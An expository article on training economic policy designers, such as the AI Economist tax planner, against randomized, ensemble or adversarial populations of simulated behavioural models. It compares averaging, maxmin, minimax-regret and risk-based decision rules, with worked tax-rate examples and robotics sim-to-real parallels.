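# Training policy designers against diverse or adversarial populations of behavioural models

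## How policies are trained on simulated people, and why the simulation may mislead

A policy designer is an algorithm or an authority that commits to a rule, such as a tax schedule, an interest-rate rule or a patrol plan, to which a population then responds. Some researchers use machine learning to search for such rules in simulated economies, where a program can test many candidates without harming anyone. The rules it finds depend on how the simulated people behave, so a rule that scores well in the simulation may do badly if real people behave differently. One remedy is to train the designer against many models of human behaviour, or against the worst model that still seems plausible. The idea comes from robotics and from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose properties are only partly known.

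### The two-level loop

Salesforce Research built a system of this kind, the AI Economist, to design income taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated world in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. A larger version has ten agents. An agent earns between 10 and 30 coins for each house it builds, depending on its skill, and every action takes some labour. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each.

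At the start of each tax year, a planner sets the marginal tax rates for seven income brackets, each between 0 and 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. The agents see the rates and decide how much to work, build and trade. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can observe market prices and what the agents own but, like real tax authorities, it can't observe how skilled the agents are.

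The planner and the agents both improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. In the AI Economist, each program is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for every available action.

The two levels have different rewards. An agent's reward is the growth of its own utility,

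u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the number of coins it holds, L is the labour it has spent so far, and η sets how quickly additional coins lose their value to it (0.23 in the experiments). The planner's reward is the growth of social welfare. Zheng and colleagues use two measures of welfare. One is a sum of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to the poor. The other is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total of coins and equality is one minus a rescaled Gini index, the usual statistic for inequality. The planner therefore faces an optimization with another optimization inside it: find the rates that maximize welfare, given that the agents do the best they can for themselves under those rates.

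Training the planner and the agents at the same time is unstable. Every change in the tax rates alters what the agents ought to do, and while they are still learning, their behaviour misleads the planner about what a rate would achieve. Zheng and colleagues therefore stagger the training. The agents first spend 50 million steps in an untaxed economy, where the penalty for working rises gradually, because an inexperienced agent that faces the full penalty and earns almost nothing learns to do nothing. The second phase, which lasts a billion steps, introduces taxes under a low cap. The planner at first sets them almost at random, so that the agents experience a wide range of tax schedules before the planner starts to optimize.

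The method passes a basic check by reproducing the results of the economist Emmanuel Saez's optimal tax formula in a simplified economy where everyone makes a single decision. In the four-agent grid world, the learned taxes beat taxes set by the Saez formula by more than 8 per cent on the utility measure and more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the margins were 2 and 8.6 per cent. High earners in the simulation learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets, but the learned taxes still outperformed the Saez taxes.

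### What a behavioural model assumes

All of these gains were obtained with one behavioural model, meaning one set of assumptions about how people respond to a policy. These assumptions must cover what people want, how well they pursue it and what they expect to happen.

The preference parameter η in the formula above can greatly change how much simulated people work. The least skilled builder earns 10 coins per house, and each house requires 2.1 units of labour. By a rough calculation that ignores taxes, materials and everything else, a builder with η = 0.23 finds another house worth the effort until they own about 880 coins, which means 88 houses. With η = 0.5, another house stops being worth the effort at about 18 coins, so the builder builds only two. A planner trained on people with η = 0.23 would therefore have learned very little about how to tax people with η = 0.5. The same parameter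 also measures risk aversion, so a person with a high η gives up more expected income in exchange for a safe income.

Zheng and colleagues state that they consider only rational behaviour. Their agents have had a billion steps of practice under taxation. The agents also share a single network, so they differ in skill, location and possessions but not in how they reason. Real taxpayers have had far less practice, and some never look at the marginal rate.

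Many decisions depend on what people expect to happen next. For example, someone who expects a tax cut next year has a reason to postpone income. The simulated taxpayers form their expectations by living under the planner's tax schedules again and again, whereas a real population meets a new schedule only once.

The nominal model is the behavioural model a designer would use if there were no doubt about how people behave. Training on this model alone risks overfitting, in which a program fits the peculiarities of its training data. Zheng and colleagues describe comparing billions of economic designs, and a search of that size selects the highest-scoring design, whether its score reflects general human behaviour or a quirk of four agents on a grid. Their results show that the selected policy can depend on where the agents start. In one family of worlds, water divides the grid and only one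 half holds both wood and stone. When the two most skilled agents start in that half and the planner optimizes equality times productivity, it sets a lower tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins than on incomes below 84. When those two agents start in the other half, the order reverses. Zheng and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence of adaptability, since the planner trained separately in each world, but it also means that a tax schedule tuned to one world may be quite wrong for a similar one.

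A policy may also fail when people behave differently from the simulated agents it was trained on. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, point out that a policy that performs well against rational agents may fail against agents who are even slightly irrational. They used the AI Economist's simulated economy to train tax policies intended to work with imperfectly rational taxpayers that the planner had not encountered in training.

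### Remedies from robotics

Roboticists met this problem earlier. They train controllers in simulation because real robots are slow, costly and easy to break, but the controllers then often fail on the hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given controller π does in the two. The performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the controller's expected total reward. No simulator matches reality exactly, but the performance gap can still be small if the controller tolerates the differences. A small performance gap is not enough, since a controller that does equally badly in both environments has a gap of zero. Without countermeasures, training tends to widen the performance gap because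 it rewards controllers for exploiting errors in the simulator.

Domain randomization aims to narrow the performance gap by randomly resampling the simulator's parameters throughout training, so that the controller doesn't specialize in one simulator. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude computer-generated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. They hypothesized that with enough variation in the simulator, the network would work on real images as if they were one more variation. On real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. Its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so some overfitting remained.

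In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) did the same for physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and in every training episode they redrew 95 parameters, including masses, friction, damping and delays. On the real arm, a controller trained without randomization failed in all ten trials. With randomization, a controller without memory succeeded in 67 per cent of trials and one with memory in 89 per cent. Memory helps because the controller can infer the properties of the puck and table from the last few movements. When the experimenters stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, the success rate was 91 per cent.

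Another of their experiments matters more for applying the method to people. Peng and colleagues turned off randomization for one parameter at a time and left the rest unchanged. With a fixed delay between actions in the simulation, success on the real arm fell from 89 to 29 per cent, and without simulated sensor noise it fell to 25 per cent. The trials were few (17 and 12), but the drops are large. A designer can vary dozens of features of a simulation and still fail because of one that it held fixed.

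Two related remedies replace the random draw. The first is an ensemble, a finite collection of separately built models on which the designer scores the same policy. Tobin and colleagues credit Mordatch and colleagues with an early example in robotics, in which a controller trained on a set of different physical models transferred better to a real robot. The second is adversarial training, which adds an opponent that learns to make the controller fail. In policy design, the opponent is an adversarial population of simulated agents who learn, within limits, to lower the designer's objective. The limits define an uncertainty set, the family of behavioural models or responses that the policy is meant to withstand.

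Designing for the average case and designing for the worst case produce different policies. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) explain in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that domain randomization minimizes the expected cost over the sampled systems, whereas robust control prepares for the worst system in the set and is often too cautious. On a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they also find that drawing new systems at every step gives better and more consistent controllers than using a fixed sample, for the same amount of computation. Redrawing is easy when a model has a few adjustable parameters. An ensemble is the natural choice when the alternatives are rival economic models that different research groups have spent years building, because redrawing is then hardly possible.

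Randomization can also be too broad. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises engineers to measure what they can and randomize only over the remaining uncertainty. A controller trained on a very wide range may be too cautious even on the nominal robot, because it uses actions that are safe across the whole range. The training also offers little protection when real conditions fall far outside that range.

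Researchers began applying these ideas to economics soon after the AI Economist. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up using the same framework, warns that learned policies may not work in the real world if they are not robust to errors in the simulation. It reports that simple log-linear policies were robust to changes in the simulation's parameters.

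### Where people differ from friction

People often change their behaviour in response to a policy, and may try to get around it, whereas the friction between a puck and a table does not change because the robot has a new controller. Aljalbout and colleagues note that physical parameters do drift, but this is because joints wear and motors heat up. Robotics has the same problem as policy design when robots work around people. Simulated humans are mostly simple figures with preset movements and basic reactions, and a controller can learn to exploit them in ways that a real person would not allow.

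The AI Economist gives a measured example of this problem. The Saez formula needs an elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to taxation. When Zheng and colleagues estimated it from the taxes and incomes in their simulation, as an economist would from real records, they got about 0.87. The value that produced the best taxes was around 3. They attribute much of the gap to interactions between the agents. A higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and cut the incomes of the two least skilled agents, neither of whom earned enough to pay that rate. Even a designer who randomized the elasticity between, say, half and double its estimated value would have missed the best value, because that range ends at about 1.74.

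The general objection, which economists call the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas, is that a behavioural relation estimated under one policy may change when the policy changes. Records of how people responded to old taxes can therefore be a misleading guide to how they will respond to new ones.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework does not suffer from the critique, because its agents adapt to every tax schedule the planner tries. This is true only of responses that follow from the agents' utility function. The programmers fixed that function in advance, along with the assumption that people maximize it. Even a correct utility function does not always determine how people respond. Under the same tax, a group of interacting people may settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a policy should do well in all of them.

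A robotics laboratory can also test its controller on the real machine, correct the simulator and train again. Peng and colleagues ran 28 trials with their puck. A government can rarely try out a tax on the whole country, and it cannot repeat the trial 28 times.

The following cases come from machine learning, monetary economics, public finance and security. In each, researchers specified a range of human behaviour that a policy had to cope with and scored policies across it. Most of these tests use other simulated populations, so they show only that policies transfer from one simulator to another. Adversarial training in robotics had got no further than this when Peng and colleagues reviewed it in 2017.

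Tests on people are rarer. For the first version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and applied a learned tax schedule to them without recalibrating it. The schedule balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez taxes did and achieved higher welfare on the measure that favours low incomes. Zheng and colleagues call this a preliminary suggestion that the method could work in more general settings.

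## Three criteria for choosing a policy when behaviour is uncertain

A designer who tries a policy on several behavioural models gets a score from each, and a single policy rarely scores best on all of them. The designer therefore needs a rule for weighing a good result under one model against a bad result under another. Statisticians and economists have argued about such rules since the 1930s.

Let W(π, m) be the welfare that policy π produces when people behave according to model m, where m is one of the models in the uncertainty set. Three rules are in common use:

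- Bayesian averaging: choose the π that maximizes Σ p(m) W(π, m), where p(m) is the probability of model m.
- Maxmin: choose the π that maximizes the smallest value of W(π, m) over all m.
- Minimax regret: choose the π that minimizes the largest value of W*(m) − W(π, m) over all m, where W*(m) is the most welfare that any available policy could produce under m.

The difference W*(m) − W(π, m) is the designer's regret. Only Bayesian averaging requires probabilities.

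### One tax rate, two possible responses

Suppose a government wants to maximise revenue from a flat income tax at rate t. People earn less when they keep less of what they earn, so total income, as a share of what it would be without the tax, is (1−t)^e, where e is the elasticity. Revenue is t(1−t)^e, and for a known e it peaks at t = 1/(1+e).

The government's advisers think e is either 0.2 or 1. If it is 0.2, the best rate is 0.833, which raises 0.582. If it is 1, the best rate is 0.50, which raises 0.250.

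Every positive rate raises less under the strong response (e = 1) than under the weak one, so the strong response is always the worst case and the maxmin rate is 0.50. If people respond weakly, this rate raises 0.435 instead of the maximum of 0.582, a loss of about 25 per cent.

As the government raises the rate from 0.50, its regret falls if e is 0.2 and grows if e is 1. The larger of the two regrets is smallest where they are equal, at a rate of about 0.69. Averaging over the two values of e with equal probabilities gives a rate of about 0.705.

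| Rate | Best according to | Revenue if e = 0.2 | Revenue if e = 1 | Average revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | maxmin | 0.435 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.147 |
| 0.69 | minimax regret | 0.546 | 0.214 | 0.380 | 0.036 |
| 0.705 | equal-weight averaging | 0.552 | 0.208 | 0.380 | 0.042 |
| 0.833 | a designer certain that e = 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.139 | 0.361 | 0.111 |

Minimax regret and averaging give nearly the same rate here, but only because the weights are equal. Averaging would give exactly the minimax-regret rate if the probability of e = 1 were about 0.535, and a rate far from it if the probabilities were more unequal.

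The minimax-regret rate also depends on how the government measures a shortfall. A regret of 0.036 is 6 per cent of the best possible revenue if e is 0.2, but over 14 per cent if e is 1. A government that wanted to minimise its largest percentage loss would set the rate at about 0.65, where it would lose 9 per cent in either case.

### Averaging and the choice of prior

Domain randomization is a form of Bayesian averaging. Each probability p(m) is how often the simulator draws model m, even if the programmer did not think of it as a belief.

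Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, match training methods to rules from decision theory. They equate domain randomization, which samples uniformly, with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another.

Averaging works best when the designer has good grounds for the probabilities, such as estimates of e from many past tax reforms. No other policy then has higher expected welfare than the one chosen by averaging, and the designer can revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

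Without such grounds, the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing new evidence) can determine the policy. In the tax example, raising the probability of e = 1 from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the best rate from about 0.82 to 0.54. A uniform prior does not avoid the problem, because the probabilities depend on which quantity is uniform. Suppose e could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1. Drawing e uniformly gives elasticities below 0.6 a probability of 50 per cent, while drawing the revenue-maximizing rate 1/(1+e) uniformly gives them a probability of 62.5 per cent.

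### Maxmin and the imagined opponent

Abraham Wald introduced maxmin into statistics in work published between 1939 and 1950. Sniedovich reports in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that Wald's only stated reason was that it is reasonable to minimize the maximum risk under complete ignorance. Here, complete ignorance means the designer knows only that the truth lies somewhere in the uncertainty set.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a more general rule from axioms about preferences. Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions and picks the option whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest. The rule reduces to Bayesian averaging when the set contains a single distribution, and to Wald's maxmin when it contains every possible distribution over the models. A government that knew only that the probability of e = 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would use 0.6, the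 worst value for revenue, and set the tax at about 0.66.

Adversarial training approximates maxmin, but the adversary may fail to find the worst model, and the designer's and adversary's choices may never converge. One of Sniedovich's payoff tables shows how the second problem can arise. Policy A yields 2 under the first model and 3 under the second, while policy B yields 4 and 1. The maxmin policy is A, which guarantees 2. But if the adversary chooses the first model, the designer does better by switching to B. The adversary then moves to the second model, the designer returns to A, and the adversary returns to the first model, restarting the cycle. Maxmin assumes that the designer commits to a policy and the adversary responds to it, so training has to follow that order, for example by giving the adversary time to learn its best response to each policy before the policy changes.

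Economists have long objected that maxmin treats nature as an adversary. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow compared an action that pays either 100 or 0, depending on which of two hypotheses is true, with an action that pays 1 in both cases. Maxmin favours the sure 1. Arrow thought it unreasonable to give up a chance of 100 for a guaranteed 1, and noted that no amount of observation would change the choice. His objection is much weaker where there is a real opponent, as in security.

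Sniedovich describes the caution of maxmin as an insurance premium, and one of his examples shows how high the premium can be. A decision maker must choose among five levels of protection for a public facility against natural disasters. The highest level costs 12 million dollars and prevents all damage. The next level down costs 6 million and prevents all damage in four of the five scenarios, but in the fifth, damage brings its total cost to 13 million. Under maxmin, the decision maker chooses the highest level because it has the lowest worst-case cost. This means spending an extra 6 million in four scenarios to save 1 million in the other.

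Maxmin makes sense when the worst outcome would be ruinous or irreversible, so that avoiding it justifies even much worse results in other cases. Losing some revenue from a tax that the government can change next year is neither ruinous nor irreversible.

### Sims's objection and the reply

In 2001 the economist Christopher Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, criticized the use of worst-case methods in monetary policy, arguing that they are shortcuts to Bayesian decisions rather than improvements on them. Under fairly general conditions, a maxmin policy is also the best policy for an averager with a particular prior, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. In the tax example, this prior makes e = 1 certain. Sims thinks working out such priors is useful because a policymaker may find on reflection that one is close to what they believe. If the prior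 makes no sense, they should discard the result. A finance ministry that considers the two elasticities about equally likely has no reason to act as though it were sure of one of them.

Maxmin also violates the sure-thing principle, a consistency requirement in Savage's theory of decisions. Roughly, if you would prefer an option whether or not an event happens, you should prefer it before you know whether the event will happen. Sims points out that someone who applies maxmin separately to each decision may act in ways that no single set of beliefs could justify. For example, a wage subsidy meant to draw people into work does worst if people respond weakly. A government that used maxmin for both the tax and the subsidy would set the tax as if e were certainly 1 and the subsidy as if e were certainly 0.2.

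Such a person may even accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, they might hold two tickets, one that pays a pound if e is 0.2 and one that pays a pound if e is 1. Each ticket alone pays nothing in its worst case. If they judged each sale separately by maxmin, they would sell both tickets for a penny each, and so exchange a guaranteed pound for two pence.

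Sims was at least as concerned about which uncertainties the researchers chose to study. They guarded against errors in a model's coefficients while making firm assumptions about larger questions. In his view, economists did not know whether inflation affects output in the long run, or how easily an economy could slide into a deflation that its central bank could not stop. The models he reviewed left out the limit on how far interest rates can fall below zero, which makes such a deflation dangerous. He feared that the language of robustness would distract from such doubts.

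Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose work was among Sims's targets, have defended the worst-case approach. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), they and their colleagues start from a single approximating model, which corresponds to the nominal model here, and surround it with models that would be hard to distinguish from it with finite data. To calculate how badly a rule could perform, they imagine a malevolent agent who picks the worst of these models.

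Hansen and colleagues also show that a robust rule has a Bayesian interpretation, because it is the best rule under a suitably distorted version of the approximating model. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe a household that distrusts its model of its future income, so it forecasts with a distorted model and saves more as a precaution. In their numerical example, the household consumes and saves exactly as it would if it trusted its model but were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9995 per period instead of 0.9971.

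In a 2005 interview, Evans and Honkapohja asked Sargent whether this kind of decision making could be recast in Bayesian terms. He said that it could after the fact, since one can find a prior that justifies the choice. It could not be done beforehand, he said, because the set of errors that the decision maker fears is too big to put a prior on. Sargent thought Sims was critical because he was convinced that it is worthwhile to represent such fears within the Bayesian framework. He added that some of Sims's early work resembled min-max analysis and had helped inspire the research on robustness.

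Sims and Sargent therefore agree that a robust choice implies a prior, but disagree about whether a policymaker must be willing to defend it. Sims has the stronger case when there are few models, as with two elasticities, because the policymaker can easily state some probabilities and see how extreme the implied prior is. Sargent's argument is stronger when the family contains thousands of simulated populations that differ in many ways at once. But his argument does not address Sims's complaint about the choice of uncertainties, since planning for the worst case in a badly chosen family does not protect against a model outside it.

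### Regret and a second designer

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a modification of Wald's rule. More recently, the economist Charles Manski has argued for using minimax regret to choose public policies when the evidence leaves their effects ambiguous.

The main attraction of minimax regret is that cases where no policy can do well don't distort the choice. Suppose the uncertainty set included a population that stops earning at any positive tax rate. Every rate would then have a worst-case revenue of zero, and under maxmin the government would have no reason to prefer one rate to another. Regret under this model is also zero at every rate, because no policy could have done better, so the model doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice. In Sniedovich's disaster example, the low and medium levels of protection tie for the smallest maximum regret, at 3 million dollars. The highest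 level, which is the maxmin choice, has the largest, at 12 million.

Dennis and colleagues met the same problem when they trained programs to find their way through mazes. An adversary that was rewarded for every failure learned to wall off the goal, which taught the program nothing. Random placement of the blocks had the opposite fault, since it rarely produced anything like a wall. Their alternative, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three programs together:

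1. The adversary sets the free parameters of the environment, such as the positions of the blocks.
2. The protagonist, which is the program that the researchers want to train, attempts the resulting maze several times. A second program called the antagonist does the same.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

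The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the protagonist and antagonist both fail. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet solve, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. In unfamiliar mazes, protagonists trained this way did better than programs trained with domain randomization or with an ordinary adversary.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences within either group. Neither maxmin nor averaging guarantees this. The result is less useful for taxation, where revenue varies smoothly and no single rate is best for every population.

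To apply PAIRED to taxation, one would train a second tax planner as the antagonist and let the adversary choose how the simulated people behave. The regret estimate would only be as good as this second planner. If both planners overlooked the same kind of tax schedule, the estimated regret would be close to zero even though a much better policy existed.

A more basic objection is that minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two policies when a third, lower-ranked policy is added. Suppose a legislature uses minimax regret to choose between two tax rates, 0.60 and 0.79. The lower rate raises 0.500 if e is 0.2 and 0.240 if e is 1, and the higher rate raises 0.578 and 0.166. The largest regret is 0.079 for the lower rate and 0.074 for the higher one, so the legislature chooses 0.79. Now someone proposes a rate of 0.50. Its largest regret is 0.143, the highest of the three, but it would raise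 0.250 if e were 1, more than either of the others. The largest regret of the 0.79 rate therefore grows to 0.084, while that of the 0.60 rate stays at 0.079, so the legislature now chooses 0.60.

Maxmin and averaging can't produce this reversal, because they score each policy without reference to the others. In policy design, whoever draws up the list of options could use the reversal to manipulate the outcome by adding proposals that are bound to lose. A designer can reduce this risk by fixing the full range of permissible policies in advance.

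### Between the average and the worst case

A policy with the best average may still do very badly under some models, while a maxmin policy may give up a lot of performance under other models to do better under a single one. A compromise is to maximize the conditional value at risk. The designer picks a fraction ε and scores each policy by its average over the models under which it does worst, taking just enough of them to make up a share ε of the total probability. This is Bayesian averaging when ε = 1, and it approaches maxmin as ε shrinks towards zero.

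In the tax example with equal probabilities, setting ε to 0.75 gives the strong response two-thirds of the weight. The best rate is then about 0.63, which brings in 0.518 if e is 0.2 and 0.232 if e is 1. When ε is 0.5 or less, the strong response gets all the weight, and the best rate is the maxmin rate of 0.50.

In 1952, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested a different compromise, which limits how far the worst case can fall below the maxmin policy's and chooses the policy with the best average within that limit. If the government were willing to give up a tenth of the guaranteed 0.250, it could raise the rate to about 0.66. A legislature might find this limit easier to debate than a value of ε, because the limit is an amount of revenue.

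In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) turned conditional value at risk into a training method. In each round, their algorithm draws a batch of simulators from a probability distribution and runs the current controller once in each. It ranks the runs by total reward and updates the controller using only the worst fraction ε. Training with a small ε from the start was unstable, which they attributed to a lack of early exploration. A controller that learns only from its worst runs may never reach high-reward behaviour. They therefore began with ε = 1 and lowered it after a few rounds.

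The method was tested on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Controllers trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A controller trained on a range of masses, with ε = 0.1, hopped well at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss of performance at any of them.

EPOpt ranks runs rather than models, so a run can fall in the worst tenth through bad luck, which is more likely in an economy with large random shocks. The method also draws its models from a probability distribution, which raises the problem of choosing a prior. Rajeswaran and colleagues address this by running the controller on the target system and updating the distribution with the data, which is much harder when the target is a country.

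The hopping robot became robust with almost no loss of performance, but the tax example shows that this is not always possible. The robot's controller observes the robot's movements and can adjust from moment to moment, so one controller can suit many masses. A flat tax rate is fixed, and no single rate is best for both elasticities. A tax rule that changed the rate in response to observed income could avoid part of this trade-off, provided that people did not change their behaviour to influence the rule.

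## Randomizing preferences and rationality in economic simulators

A designer can apply domain randomization to an economy by randomly varying the simulated people, rather than the masses and frictions of a robot arm. For robotics, *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) allows anything about the task to vary except the reward and the discount factor. But an economic designer is unsure about the simulated people's rewards and discount factors, which represent what people want and how patient they are.

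A tax simulator called TaxAI has a utility function that shows what there is to draw. Mi, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *TaxAI*, give each household the lifetime utility

Σ β^t [ c^(1−η) / (1−η) − h^(1+γ) / (1+γ) ],

where c is what the household consumes in period t and h is the hours it works. The risk aversion η does the same job as in the AI Economist. The discount factor β measures patience. If a period is a year, a household with β = 0.95 gives utility ten years away 60 per cent of the weight it gives to utility now, and one with β = 0.90 gives it 35 per cent. The parameter γ sets how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. To these a designer can add a fourth parameter, λ, for how far people fall short of maximizing their utility. The four numbers make up a type, m = (η, β, γ, λ). In TaxAI the first three are the same for every household, and there is no λ.

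### Training the planner

A planner can learn from a randomized population in four steps:

1. The program trains the agents first. In each episode it draws a type and a random tax schedule. The agents' network receives both as inputs, along with each agent's wealth and skill, and learns to maximize the utility of that type.
2. The program freezes the network, which can now respond to any schedule as any type would.
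3. The program draws a new type. The planner, which can't see the draw, commits to a tax policy. The agents respond to it, and the simulator adds up the welfare.
4. After a batch of such episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the planner towards the policies that produced more welfare, and training returns to step 3.

The planner's objective is Bayesian averaging with the sum written as an expectation:

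maximize E[ W(π, b(π, m), m) ] over policies π, with m drawn from p,

where b(π, m) is the behaviour that people of type m adopt under policy π. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the same kind of objective for robots, with an expectation over friction, masses and so on, but without b.

The type appears a second time in W, because it affects what counts as welfare as well as how people behave. Under the AI Economist's formula, 100 coins are worth 43.7 units of utility to someone with η = 0.23 but only 18 to someone with η = 0.5. A planner that maximizes the average sum of utilities will therefore favour populations with a low η, only because their utility function gives larger numbers. Measuring welfare in money, or as a share of the best achievable for each type, avoids this.

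Step 1 saves a great deal of computation because the agents don't have to relearn each time the planner changes its policy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, tested this idea without types. They call the designer a leader and the members of the population followers. They first trained a follower against random leader policies, then trained the leader against that follower. Their main tests were small two-player games, such as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where three choices are enough to describe the leader's policy: its opening move, its response to cooperation and its response to defection. The follower received these three choices as input. The leader reached the best possible result, or very nearly, after about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. A rival method's published results took 1.28 billion steps. A tax schedule with seven brackets takes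 more than three choices to describe, so the saving in an economy could be smaller.

One network can also learn to act on many different preferences. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) introduced *ADAGE*, a general framework for simulations in which both the agents and their environment adapt. They used it to train a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell. Its reward was ω times its profit plus (1−ω) times its market share, with ω drawn from five values between 0 and 1. A single network that received ω as an input closely reproduced the behaviour of five networks each trained on one value. However, the other traders followed fixed rules, whereas in a simulated economy every agent would have to adapt to the others as well as to its own type.

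Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that the planner's learning algorithm can fail if the agents jump straight to their best response, because some situations then never arise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader that would punish defection induces the follower to cooperate, so the leader never has to punish, and the algorithm gets no useful data about whether punishing is worthwhile. A penalty for tax evasion could disappear from a learned policy in the same way if it worked so well that nobody evaded. To prevent this, Gerstgrasser and Parkes start each training episode by asking the leader what it would do in the situations that matter to the followers, and they treat its answers as part of the episode. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Stackelberg POMDP* and warn that the leader must follow the same policy when it answers and when it plays, because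 otherwise it can learn to show the followers one policy and use another. They also warn that if the algorithm learns only from the play that follows the questions, its updates can on average make the leader worse.

### Noisy rationality

The usual way to make simulated people imperfectly rational is to let them choose each option with a probability that rises with its utility:

P(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(b)/λ),

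where U(a) is the utility a person expects from option a and the sum runs over all the options b. Computer scientists call this function a softmax, and economists call the behaviour quantal response. When λ is close to zero, people almost always choose the best option. When it is very large, they choose at random. Suppose one option is better than another by one unit of utility. With λ = 0.1, people virtually always pick the better one. With λ = 1 they pick it 73 per cent of the time, and with λ = 10 only 52 per cent. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. With λ = 1, people choose an option that is worse by five units less than 1 per cent of the time.

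In reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus has the same effect. Entropy, H = −Σ P(a) log P(a), measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the options. If the agent maximizes its expected utility plus λH, setting the derivative with respect to each P(a) to zero gives U(a) = λ log P(a) plus a constant, which rearranges into the softmax. Programmers often use an entropy bonus to keep agents exploring early in training, but to model noisy people they leave it in place permanently.

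Evans and colleagues describe the same behaviour in terms of a penalty on processing information. Their agents lose λ for each unit by which their choices diverge from a default of choosing uniformly at random. With K options, this divergence equals log K − H, where H is the entropy of the choices, so subtracting the penalty differs from adding an entropy bonus only by a constant.

They used it to match an experiment in which people forecast the price of a good, and their forecasts determined the supply and therefore the price. Real participants produced larger price swings than perfectly rational ones would have. The program drew a separate λ for each simulated producer from a normal distribution, and an outer learning algorithm tuned the distribution's mean and spread until the simulated prices resembled the real ones. The mean error was 0.005, against 0.013 for simulated producers with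 no information cost and 0.010 for the theoretical equilibrium. The fitting and the scoring used data from the same experiment, which favours the fitted model. Still, the result gives a designer some evidence for the distribution of λ, which would otherwise be a guess.

A designer who draws λ and η independently may get an unintended result, because λ only has meaning relative to the units of utility. If two people with λ = 1 are given a free choice between 100 coins and 110, then under the AI Economist's formula the one with η = 0.23 takes the 110 coins 97 per cent of the time, and the one with η = 0.5 takes them only 73 per cent of the time. The second person looks less rational, although both have the same λ. Scaling λ to the typical differences in utility for each type would fix this.

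Quantal response also leaves out systematic mistakes, because under a softmax the best option is always the most likely one. Someone who confuses their average tax rate with their marginal rate will usually choose the wrong number of hours to work, and no value of λ reproduces that. A designer who considers this mistake plausible has to add it as a separate behavioural model.

### Shared and individual draws

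The program can draw one type for the whole population or a separate type for each person. If it draws η separately for each of 100 people with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of their average is 0.05/√100, or 0.005. For 10,000 households, the most that TaxAI can simulate, it is 0.0005. The planner therefore faces almost the same population in every episode, even though the people in it differ from one another. If the program also adds a shared draw with standard deviation s to everyone's η, the variance of the average becomes s² + 0.05²/n for n people, which stays above s² however large n is.

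In the flat-tax example, suppose each of 100 taxpayers has an elasticity of 0.2 or 1 with equal probability, drawn either once for everyone or separately for each person. Total revenue is the sum of individual payments, so its expected value is the same under shared and individual draws, and a rate of about 0.705 maximizes it. At that rate, revenue per person is either 0.552 or 0.208 with a shared draw, but about 0.380 with a standard deviation of only 0.017 with individual draws. This difference matters to a government that maximizes its average revenue in the worst half of cases, which would choose a rate of 0.50 with shared draws and about 0.69 with individual ones.

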